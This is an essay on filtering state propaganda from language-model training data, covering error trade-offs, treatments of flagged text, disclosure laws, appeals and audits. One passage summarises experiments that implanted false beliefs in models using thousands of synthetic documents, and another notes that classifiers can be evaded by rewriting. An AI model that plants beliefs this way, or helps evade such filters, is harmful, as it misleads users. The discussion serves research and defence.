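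Before seeing any results, the developer writes down the largest gap between camps' false positive rates that it will accept, because otherwise it will be tempted to decide that whatever gap it finds is small. For example, in a corpus with 10 million harmless documents per camp, a limit of half a percentage point would still allow one camp to lose 50,000 more of them than another. A developer who finds that difference hard to defend in public should choose a lower limit.

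The rule should also require the whole margin of error to fall within the limit. With only 1,000 documents per camp, the real gap could be half a point or more even if the measured gap is zero. If the margin is too wide, the developer should enlarge the sample. If the classifier fails, the developer can retrain it or narrow the definition, but must then test it on new documents, because a classifier adjusted until it passes on the old ones may have learned only those.

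## Setting the threshold and treating the flagged text

Even a classifier that passes its tests only gives each document a score, so the developer has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with the documents above it. These choices depend on each other, because a mistaken flag does much more harm if the developer deletes the document than if the developer only labels it.

### Two thresholds for a billion documents

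Suppose a corpus holds a billion documents and 2 million of them (0.2%) are propaganda. State-controlled outlets supply about 0.2% of English web pages, although not everything they publish is propaganda and other sources publish it too. The developer can run the same classifier at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
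| Propaganda flagged | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Harmless documents flagged | about 10 million | about 1 million |
| Precision | about 15% | about 55% |
| Propaganda missed | 200,000 | 800,000 |

At the lower threshold, about 17 of every 20 flags are mistakes, because harmless documents so greatly outnumber propaganda.

Statistics can't say which threshold is right. Moving from the higher to the lower one catches 600,000 more pieces of propaganda and flags about 9 million more harmless documents, or 15 for each extra catch. If the developer deletes what it flags, it has to weigh one kind of harm against another. Let *m* be the harm of leaving one piece of propaganda in the corpus and *w* the harm of deleting one harmless document. The total harm is

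*m* × (propaganda missed) + *w* × (harmless documents deleted)

The lower threshold is best only if *m* is at least 15 times *w*. If *m* is less than about 0.8 times *w*, even the higher threshold does more harm than good, and the developer should delete nothing. Nobody has measured either quantity, so whoever sets the threshold, even an engineer, is making a political judgment.

Engineers often avoid the question by choosing the threshold with the highest F1, a standard score that combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Rathi and Radford did this when they filtered medical text. In the example, F1 is 0.26 at the lower threshold and 0.57 at the higher one. But F1 has a built-in trade-off between the two errors that was not designed for propaganda.

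OpenAI made the opposite choice for DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. It set its filters for violent and sexual images to catch nearly everything, and lost about 5% of its data, most of it harmless. The company reasoned that it could train a model on more data later, but that removing something the model had already learned would be much harder. This reasoning is weaker when the filter targets propaganda, because a developer can't add missing reports about a war without knowing which ones are missing.

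The mistakes will also fall mostly on a few subjects. Suppose 50 million of the billion documents concern war, elections or foreign relations, and nearly all the flags land among them. The lower threshold would then delete more than a fifth of the honest writing on those subjects. That rate is plausible, since Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.4 would wrongly flag about 14% of Russian search results that did not support the Kremlin's narratives. Such pages are harder to judge than ordinary political news, though.

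As with Tilde's topic clusters, the developer could have a large model check the 11.8 million documents flagged at the lower threshold before deleting any. If the model confirmed 90% of the propaganda and wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless documents, the developer would delete 1.6 million pieces of propaganda and about 1 million harmless documents. The higher threshold would delete less propaganda and about as many harmless documents. The gain from the second check would be smaller if the small classifier had learned from the large model's labels, since the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

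### The alternatives to deletion

| Treatment | What the developer does | What researchers have tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Deletes flagged documents or passages | Medical and toxic text |
| Downweight | Counts a flagged document as a fraction of one | Images, in reverse, to repair a filter |
| Deduplicate | Keeps one copy of repeated text | Images and general web text |
| Mark | Adds the source to each document | General web text, news and toxic text |
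| Add | Finds more text from suppressed viewpoints | Fact-checks |
| Correct later | Leaves the corpus alone and adjusts the model | Toxic text |

No published experiment seems to have treated the propaganda in a corpus in any of these ways and compared the resulting model with one trained on the untreated corpus. Bergmanis and colleagues, for example, did not train an unfiltered version of TildeOpen. The evidence for each treatment therefore comes mostly from other material, and some of it applies to propaganda better than the rest.

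### What a filter removes by accident

In the broadest test of side effects, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters for harmful language over about 500,000 English web pages and counted whose names disappeared. The list of "bad" words used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier from another open corpus, Dolma, removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Among the Western women whose mentions disappeared, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering.

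Part of this gap comes from filters working as intended. But filters can also remove text about a group because other people write about that group in a harmful way. A propaganda filter could similarly remove some writing about Ukrainians, because so much Russian propaganda is about them. The benchmark measured pages, not models, so it doesn't show how much a trained model would change.

To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered images and one on unfiltered images. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo" it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered version drew some women. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that its data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and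 that the classifiers might also be biased.

The company kept its filter and changed how much each remaining image counted. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and set

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if there were four copies of it. Images similar to the deleted ones therefore counted for more. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. The next year, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as hateful imagery, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

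Any developer can check what a filter removed by counting the names of countries, parties and towns before and after filtering. OpenAI's count took a few minutes. Correcting the imbalance by reweighting is harder, because weights only amplify the text that is left. If a filter deleted nine-tenths of the Russian pages about a battle, each remaining page would have to count ten times, and so would its errors. The weights could also bring back the slant, since the pages most similar to the deleted propaganda would gain the most weight. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier that picked up only broad categories. Weights for a propaganda filter would have to restore coverage of the war without restoring one side's account of it.

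### Removing passages instead of documents

A filter can also work on individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to score every token. They tried replacing the medical tokens with a placeholder, and also tried keeping them in the model's input without training the model to predict them.

Removing tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also removed medical knowledge far more thoroughly. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document removal, the figure was about one thirtieth.

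This method should suit copied propaganda. Most pages that matched Chinese state articles in Waight and colleagues' study shared only some passages with them. If a newspaper quotes a communiqué to refute it, the refutation could stay in the training data, and with the second method the model would still read the quotation as context. But medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas an article can be propaganda because of what its author left out, and a classifier can't flag text that isn't there.

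### Downweighting and removing copies

If a developer gives flagged documents a weight of one quarter, the 1.8 million pieces of propaganda at the lower threshold count as 450,000 and the 10 million harmless documents as 2.5 million. The ratio of mistakes to correct decisions is the same as with deletion, so downweighting doesn't make up for a poor classifier. But it does limit the damage from the worst mistakes, because the model can still learn from the only report of an event if that report is wrongly flagged.

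Deduplication requires no political judgment, but many corpora are only partly deduplicated. Li, Haider and colleagues note that FineWeb removes repeats within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing them across the whole corpus would cut their count of state media articles from 118 million to 58 million. But other publishers' pages also recur between crawls, so state media's share of the corpus might hardly fall.

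OpenAI removed near-duplicate images from an image model's training data, which cut the data by almost a quarter. The original model had occasionally reproduced a training image. OpenAI found no copies in 50,000 attempts with the new model, and people slightly preferred its pictures. Removing near-duplicate text would probably reduce how often a language model recites state slogans, but it would miss articles that an operator has rewritten with a language model, because few of their phrases match.

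### Marking text with its source

A developer can keep a document and tell the model where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, but did not train the model to predict the name. For the last 10% they left the names out, so that the model would also work without them. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

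The names also gave users some control. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the names help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A developer therefore doesn't have to call any outlet a propagandist or choose a threshold.

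*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect with a simple model of text from several sources. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the words so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text)

where the sum runs over the sources. Suppose state media would answer a question about Crimea with the Kremlin's position 80% of the time, and other sources 5% of the time. If a neutral question suggests a 10% chance of state media, the model gives the Kremlin's position 12.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05). If the user writes in the Kremlin's vocabulary and the chance rises to 60%, the figure is 50%. A label for an independent source would bring it down to 5%, whatever the user's vocabulary.

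Experiments on news show a smaller benefit. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news labelled with its web address, country and continent, then asked them questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. Models with 3 billion parameters switched correctly between two countries' answers in 24.1% of cases when trained with labels and 21.4% without. This ability could be harmful for disputed claims, because a chatbot that adapts its answer to the user's country might give each population its own government's account of a war.

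Labels can also hurt when prompts are short, as many questions to chatbots are. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were reading.

A warning that a text is false may do even less than a source label. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) further trained models on thousands of invented documents supporting false claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. Yet when shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it was false.

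Even a neutral tag at the top of each document mainly reduced how often the model produced the claim unprompted, and left its belief in the claim largely intact. The test was harsh because all the added documents supported the claim, whereas a web corpus usually contains other accounts. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that labelling an article "propaganda" will stop a model from learning its claims. Leaving state media out of the final, unlabelled part of training would be a sensible extra step, though that too needs testing.

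### Adding the missing side

Adding text avoids deleting anybody's work, but a developer may need a lot of it. Suppose 25 of every 100 pages on a subject copy the state's articles, which is roughly the figure for Chinese pages about Central Committee meetings. To bring that share down to 10%, a developer could delete about 17 of the copies or add 150 pages from other sources. Censorship makes those 150 pages hard to find, though archives of the exile press and translations would help. Someone also still has to decide which viewpoints are suppressed and which are merely unpopular.

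Refutations are probably the best text to add first, given the evidence that fact-checks in the training data can improve a model's answers. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately keeping some falsehoods, marking each as false and pairing it with a correction. They would make up 5–10% of the text in a later stage of training. This is a position paper. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that any benefit would have to come more from the corrections than from the marks.

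### Leaving the corpus alone and correcting the model

A large advantage of correcting a model after pretraining is that the developer can change the correction later without retraining the whole model, but the correction may be incomplete. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on selected text made models less toxic when they generated text without a prompt, but some prompts still drew toxic answers.

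Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that keeping bad text in the corpus can make a model easier to correct. They trained small models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, then tried several corrections. One of these, steering, finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with toxic text and shifts the activity away from that pattern as the model writes. These are average toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

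| Correction | C4 only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Adding 4chan text to the corpus made the uncorrected model worse but improved every corrected model. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the corpus, and less well above that. The researchers think a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other ideas, so a correction disturbs less of the model's other abilities.

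The same may not be true of propaganda. A model can often drop an insult without changing the content of its answer, but if it has learned a false account of a war, correcting the answer requires different facts. A developer who wants to steer a model away from propaganda also needs labelled examples of it, so this treatment only postpones the dispute over definitions.

### Whether exposure helps a model recognise propaganda

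A model that has never seen propaganda might be worse at spotting it. Evidence on toxicity supports this. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying it, and Li, Chen and colleagues later found that their models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of their training data from 4chan rose.

Other results point the other way. Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions better after token filtering than without it, so a model can respond properly to a subject it barely knows. But refusing medical questions only requires recognising a topic, which is easier than telling two accounts of the same war apart. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models trained on documents that supported a false claim usually missed the falsehood when asked to criticise a similar text, unless the claim was implausible.

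These findings are compatible if a model learns to recognise propaganda by seeing it next to other accounts. If so, articles that quote and refute propaganda are the most valuable to keep, and a filter that deletes them along with the original does the most harm. A filtered model is unlikely to be completely ignorant of propaganda anyway, since the lower threshold in the example still misses 200,000 pieces of it. A developer could test whether the flagged text helps a model recognise propaganda by training small models with and without it and having them label the 2,183 pages in *SWARM*.

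Until somebody runs such tests, it makes sense to set higher thresholds for more drastic treatments. A developer could deduplicate the whole corpus and mark every document's source without a threshold. It could then downweight documents that score above a moderate threshold, and delete only those whose very high score a second check confirms.

### The cost for small languages

The English figures are a poor guide to languages with little text on the web. Li, Haider and colleagues calculated how much of each language's text in FineWeb-2 comes from state media, and how much of that comes from controlled outlets. Multiplying the two gives the share of a language's text that a developer would lose by blocking every controlled outlet.

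| Language | From state media | Controlled part of that | Lost if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

Blocking controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of all Uyghur web text, compared with less than 0.2% of English. The lost pages would include weather reports, health advice and football results, and a model learns both the language and the news from such pages. Māori and Scottish Gaelic also depend heavily on state media, but their broadcasters are independent, so this rule would remove none of their text.

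Keeping the text has drawbacks too. Where controlled outlets supply a tenth of the text in a language, a model has fewer other accounts to learn from, and those outlets may be describing the people who speak that language. A blocklist could even remove reporting that is critical of a government. The 2025 label for controlled outlets covers Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster with a long-running Uyghur service, so the rule would treat its reports on Xinjiang like those of the Chinese state.

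A classifier that judges documents one by one would keep the football results, but it needs Uyghur speakers, including some outside China who can speak freely, to label examples and check its mistakes. Without them, it is safer to keep the text, remove repeated copies and mark the sources. Some of the missing reporting could come from other languages. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on false claims only in English, and the models repeated them just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Accurate reports might carry over between languages in the same way, although all four have far more text on the web than Uyghur does.

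## Publishing the decision, hearing objections and auditing it

By the time training starts, a careful developer has a written definition, labelled examples, error rates for each camp and a count of what it deleted. People outside the company usually see none of this. They would need six things to judge the filter.

| What to publish | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| The definition, with its examples and earlier versions | Check whether a removal follows the rule |
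| Who labelled the examples, by country, language and politics, and which models helped | See whether one camp did the labelling |
| Every outside list the developer used, with its date | Find out whose judgment the developer adopted |
| Error rates by camp and language | See who loses most from the mistakes |
| The amount removed, by language and topic | Notice when a subject has nearly vanished |
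| A random sample of the removed text | Test the developer's other claims |

The sample of deleted articles matters most, because everything else the developer publishes is its own account of its work. Publishing the articles in full could infringe copyright, and in the EU it might breach the ban on RT's content. But Common Crawl gives every stored page a location in its archive, so a developer can publish a list of locations that readers can use to fetch the text.

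The developer also shouldn't choose which removals to show. It can publish a hash of the full removal list and then let an outsider pick entries at random. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry, so an auditor who later receives the full list can recompute the hash and confirm that the list hasn't changed.

### The EU's training summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text to their own crawlers. Large companies list the top 10% of domains, and small ones list the top 5% or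 the top 1,000, whichever is fewer.

None of the six items in the table above is compulsory. The form's section on removing content covers only content that is illegal under EU law and excludes "data selection practices", so it would not normally cover a propaganda filter. A developer that shares Tilde's view of the sanctions could report removing RT in that section, but only in general terms.

The list of domains is little help either, because it covers only text that the developer used. A newspaper may be missing because the developer filtered it out, never crawled it, found it too small to list, or took it from Common Crawl, which the list doesn't cover.

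One line of the form might still cover a propaganda filter. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset should describe in general terms how it selected that part, and deleting propaganda from Common Crawl is arguably a way of selecting. The Commission also recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they trained on text from a particular domain.

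OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a large company discloses. Where the form calls for domains, OpenAI gives categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". A reader can't tell whether the sources include Xinhua or the BBC. OpenAI names one outside list, the US Trade Representative's list of piracy markets, which it uses as a signal when excluding sites. So a company can evidently name a blocklist without revealing how it trains its models.

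The summaries have been hard to find. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 checks for grading them but had found only five to grade by mid-January. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had listed 80 summaries and graded 64 in *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that uses their method. The Lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none.

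| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In August, when the EU began to enforce the rule, no developer had named the specific sites it crawled, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which version. An outsider who doesn't know which pages a developer started with can't work out which ones its filter removed.

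A developer could delete a trillion tokens of news without changing the size band it reports on the form, because the top band covers any corpus of 10 trillion tokens or more. Maynard points out that Grok 4.5 and a model with three billion parameters both fall into that band.

Even a top grade means only that a developer filled in the form well, and the form was never meant to reveal political filtering. Enforcement has followed the same priorities. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the authorities asked more than 30 companies about copyright. An engineer who knew of a secret propaganda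 filter could now report it, but it isn't clear which rule the filter would break.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. One topic comes close to filtering, since under the enacted text, as FindLaw reproduces it, developers must state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification" and for what purpose. An earlier version, as given in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required "a description of any cleaning". Under the final wording, a developer can answer "yes, to improve quality and safety". That answer would be misleading if the purpose was to remove propaganda, so the duty to state a purpose still has some value.

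In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston checks Anthropic's disclosure against the law item by item. Anthropic gave the number of data points as "billions of tokens", which Johnston estimates is at least 10,000 times too low. When asked whether the data included aggregate consumer information, Anthropic said the data might. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be better than those of OpenAI and xAI.

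xAI sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by the end of that month, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* One appeal judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

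A law that required a company to disclose its definition of propaganda would be harder to defend in court than AB 2013. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made social platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the requirement probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. So the United States would probably have to rely on developers to publish the most important items voluntarily.

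### What platforms owe the people they moderate

Social platforms have worked under much more demanding standards. In 2018 a group of academics and civil liberties organisations drew up the Santa Clara Principles, under which a platform should publish the number of posts it removes, notify each affected user and offer an appeal to a person who did not make the original decision. A 2021 revision added that moderators should understand the language and culture of the posts they judge, and that platforms should disclose government involvement in moderation.

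The EU's Digital Services Act turned much of this into law. A platform that restricts a post must send the author a statement of reasons covering the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to object. The author has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint using only software. An author who loses can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

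Meta's Oversight Board goes further by issuing rulings on individual posts that bind the company, though its policy recommendations are not binding. Meta funds the board through a trust so that the company can't easily punish a ruling by cutting the budget.

YouTube, the European Commission and the Oversight Board have all published figures on how often appeals succeed.

| Appeal system | Share of decisions reversed |
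|---|---|
| YouTube, January to March 2020 | 25% |
| YouTube, April to June 2020 | 50% |
| Large platforms' own complaint systems in the EU, since 2024 | about 30% |
| Independent EU dispute bodies on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Oversight Board, 2023 | about 90% |

The Board's figure is a poor measure of Meta's ordinary accuracy, because the Board chose around 50 cases from roughly 400,000 appeals. YouTube's figures are more useful for thinking about a corpus filter, which works almost entirely without human checks. When the pandemic kept its reviewers at home, YouTube let software remove more videos without a human check. Removals nearly doubled, to about 11 million in three months, and the success rate of appeals doubled too.

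But users appealed only about 3% of those removals. Nobody reviewed most of the others again, so the appeals can't show how many removals were wrong. Appeals against a corpus filter would show even less, because authors don't learn that it removed their work.

Of the three Santa Clara demands, publishing numbers is easy to apply to a training corpus. Notice is much harder, because many web pages have no contact address and a filter can remove millions of pages. A successful appeal would help only the next model. The Digital Services Act doesn't fill these gaps, because its duties protect people who post on a service, and an author whose page a crawler has copied isn't using a service the developer provides.

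The same company can therefore face different duties for search and for training. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers web addresses that its search provider blocks on Anthropic's instructions. No law requires a similar count for the training corpus.

### Substitutes for notice and appeal

A public lookup would let publishers find out about removals without the developer contacting them. In 2023 the *Washington Post* and the Allen Institute for AI made a search tool for the sites in C4, and any reader could see that RT ranked 65th by amount of text and the right-wing site Breitbart 159th. A lookup for a filter would also have to show how many pages the developer collected from a domain, how many it removed, under which rule and on what date. A site's owner could prove control of the domain, for instance by posting a code on it, and then see the result for each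 page. Writers who publish on somebody else's site would still depend on its owner to check.

Objections are most useful before training, so the developer should freeze its removal list and accept complaints for perhaps 30 days before each run. Someone who didn't build the filter should rule on each complaint and give reasons. If the filter removes pages from 50,000 domains and 1% of the owners object, the reviewer will have 500 complaints. At two hours each, they would take one person a little over half a year, which costs little compared with training a large model. There is some precedent for such a channel, since Anthropic already takes requests about personal data in its training material.

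Whenever a complaint succeeds, the developer should search for similar removals and review those too, because most of the other affected authors will never complain. The developer must also keep the removed pages or their archive locations, because a page may have disappeared from the web by the time its author wins. Until the next model is ready, the developer can make sure the chatbot's live search can find the page, and can list the gap among the model's known weaknesses.

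Labels on outlets should match the date of each page, and they should expire. A label could lapse after a year unless somebody renews it with new evidence.

An outside panel can find mistakes that no author reports. Its members would draw their own random samples from the removed text, publish what they found and have the power to delay a training run. In Lazar's view, the Oversight Board's weakness is that Facebook created it alone. A developer could reduce that problem by letting press associations, universities and exile groups from different camps choose the panel's members, and by paying for several years of its work in advance.

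### Auditing open and closed corpora

An auditor can check an open corpus directly. If the developer has published its filter and named the Common Crawl versions it used, the auditor can run the filter on the same pages, confirm that it removes the same documents and read a sample of them. If the developer has published only the finished corpus, the auditor can still compare it with the original crawl. Dodge and colleagues examined the pages deleted from C4 in much this way. Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description of it.

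With a closed corpus, an auditor has only the model's answers. One approach is the phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used for Chinese state media. Suppose a model completes 5% of well-chosen phrases from outlets it trained on, and 1% of phrases from outlets it did not, because other sites quote them. A single failure is then almost worthless as evidence that the outlet is missing, since it is only 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04 times as likely if the outlet is missing as if it is present. If 100 unrelated phrases all fail, the ratio becomes

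(0.99 / 0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62

which is fairly strong evidence that the model learned little from the outlet. It doesn't reveal why, as with DFRLab's test of the Doppelgänger site. Instead of filtering the outlet, the developer may have removed repeated copies or trained the model not to recite.

More general tests of whether a model was trained on a given text have done poorly. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that they barely beat guessing for most kinds of text in the Pile. A publisher can plant unusual sentences on its pages and later look for traces of them in models, but in an experiment by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues this worked only with long sequences repeated about a thousand times, which deduplication would probably remove.

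A better test of a closed model might compare factual recall instead of wording. The auditor would collect facts that only a suspect outlet reported, and facts of similar prominence that only a comparable outlet reported, then ask the model about both with web search off. If the model answers correctly on 40% of one set and 5% of the other, something has probably kept the lower-scoring outlet's reporting out of the training data. The test could not show whether the cause was a propaganda filter or a robots.txt file that turned the crawler away.

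Developers could spare auditors the guesswork without publishing the corpus. They could let approved auditors submit documents to the propaganda classifier and see the scores, which is enough for a matched-pair test. They could also let them read removed text on the company's own computers.

### The case against disclosure

Propagandists might use published details to evade the filter. This is a good reason not to release the classifier itself, because an operator could rewrite an article until its score fell below the threshold. The other items would help operators much less. An operator who reads the definition learns that copying government scripts is risky, which is easy to guess, and the Pravda network's operators can open new domains with or without a published blocklist. Operators can use a lookup to learn which of their sites got through, but only once per training run, months after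 they wrote the articles. The developer could also keep sites under active investigation out of the lookup for a limited time and publish the number withheld.

Companies also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. In its lawsuit, xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but that xAI had not shown, for example, that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A full list of sources could plausibly help a competitor. A competitor would seem to gain less from a definition of propaganda, or from learning that 12% of one company's removals were mistakes. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*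 (2026), which describes a brief supporting California, adds that a few companies now control what the public can learn about AI systems.

The strongest objection to publishing is that it invites political pressure. NewsGuard's published ratings led a federal agency to demand its records, and the American government barred GDI's head from the country. A developer that published removals by country could expect complaints from several embassies. But keeping the list secret protects the developer only from the public, because a powerful enough government can demand it privately, without users knowing. Developers should therefore publish governments' requests along with the list. They should give the names of individual labellers only to the auditor, because some labellers may have relatives in the countries concerned.

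### A model record

A developer could fit the main facts about one filtering decision on a page. Every name, date and figure in this example is invented.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Remove government-scripted articles from Russian, Spanish and Turkish web text |
| Definition | At least half the document reproduces text that a government wrote or ordered outlets to publish, about elections, war or foreign relations. Applies to every government. Version 3; earlier versions online |
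| Who decided | Head of training data, after a vote of the outside panel (7 to 2) |
| Labellers | 24 people, four from each of two camps in each language, and the company's own language model |
| Outside lists | Two public archives of government scripts; no list of outlets |
| Treatment | Delete if the score is above 0.95 and a second model agrees. Archive locations kept for five years |
| Limit set before testing | Gap between camps' false positive rates below 0.5 percentage points, including the margin of error |
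| Russian | Pro-government press 0.34%, critical press 0.24%. Passed |
| Spanish | Pro-government press 0.04%, critical press 0.06%. Passed |
| Turkish | Pro-government press 0.30%, critical press 0.70%. Failed, so Turkish text stays unfiltered |
| Removed, by language | Russian: 240,000 of 200 million documents. Spanish: 60,000 of 300 million |
| Removed, by topic | War 170,000; foreign relations 80,000; elections 50,000 |
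| Panel's reading of removed text | 48 of 400 Russian and 50 of 400 Spanish documents did not meet the definition, which suggests about 36,000 mistaken removals |
| Propaganda caught | 64% in Russian, 58% in Spanish |
| Effect on small test models | Answers that favoured a government's account fell from 31% to 27% of 2,000 |
| Complaints, 1–30 April 2027 | 140 received, 42 upheld. 1,900 documents restored, 1,200 of which nobody had complained about |
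| Requests from governments | One, to add a newspaper. Refused |
| Expires | 31 May 2028, or at the next training run if that comes first |
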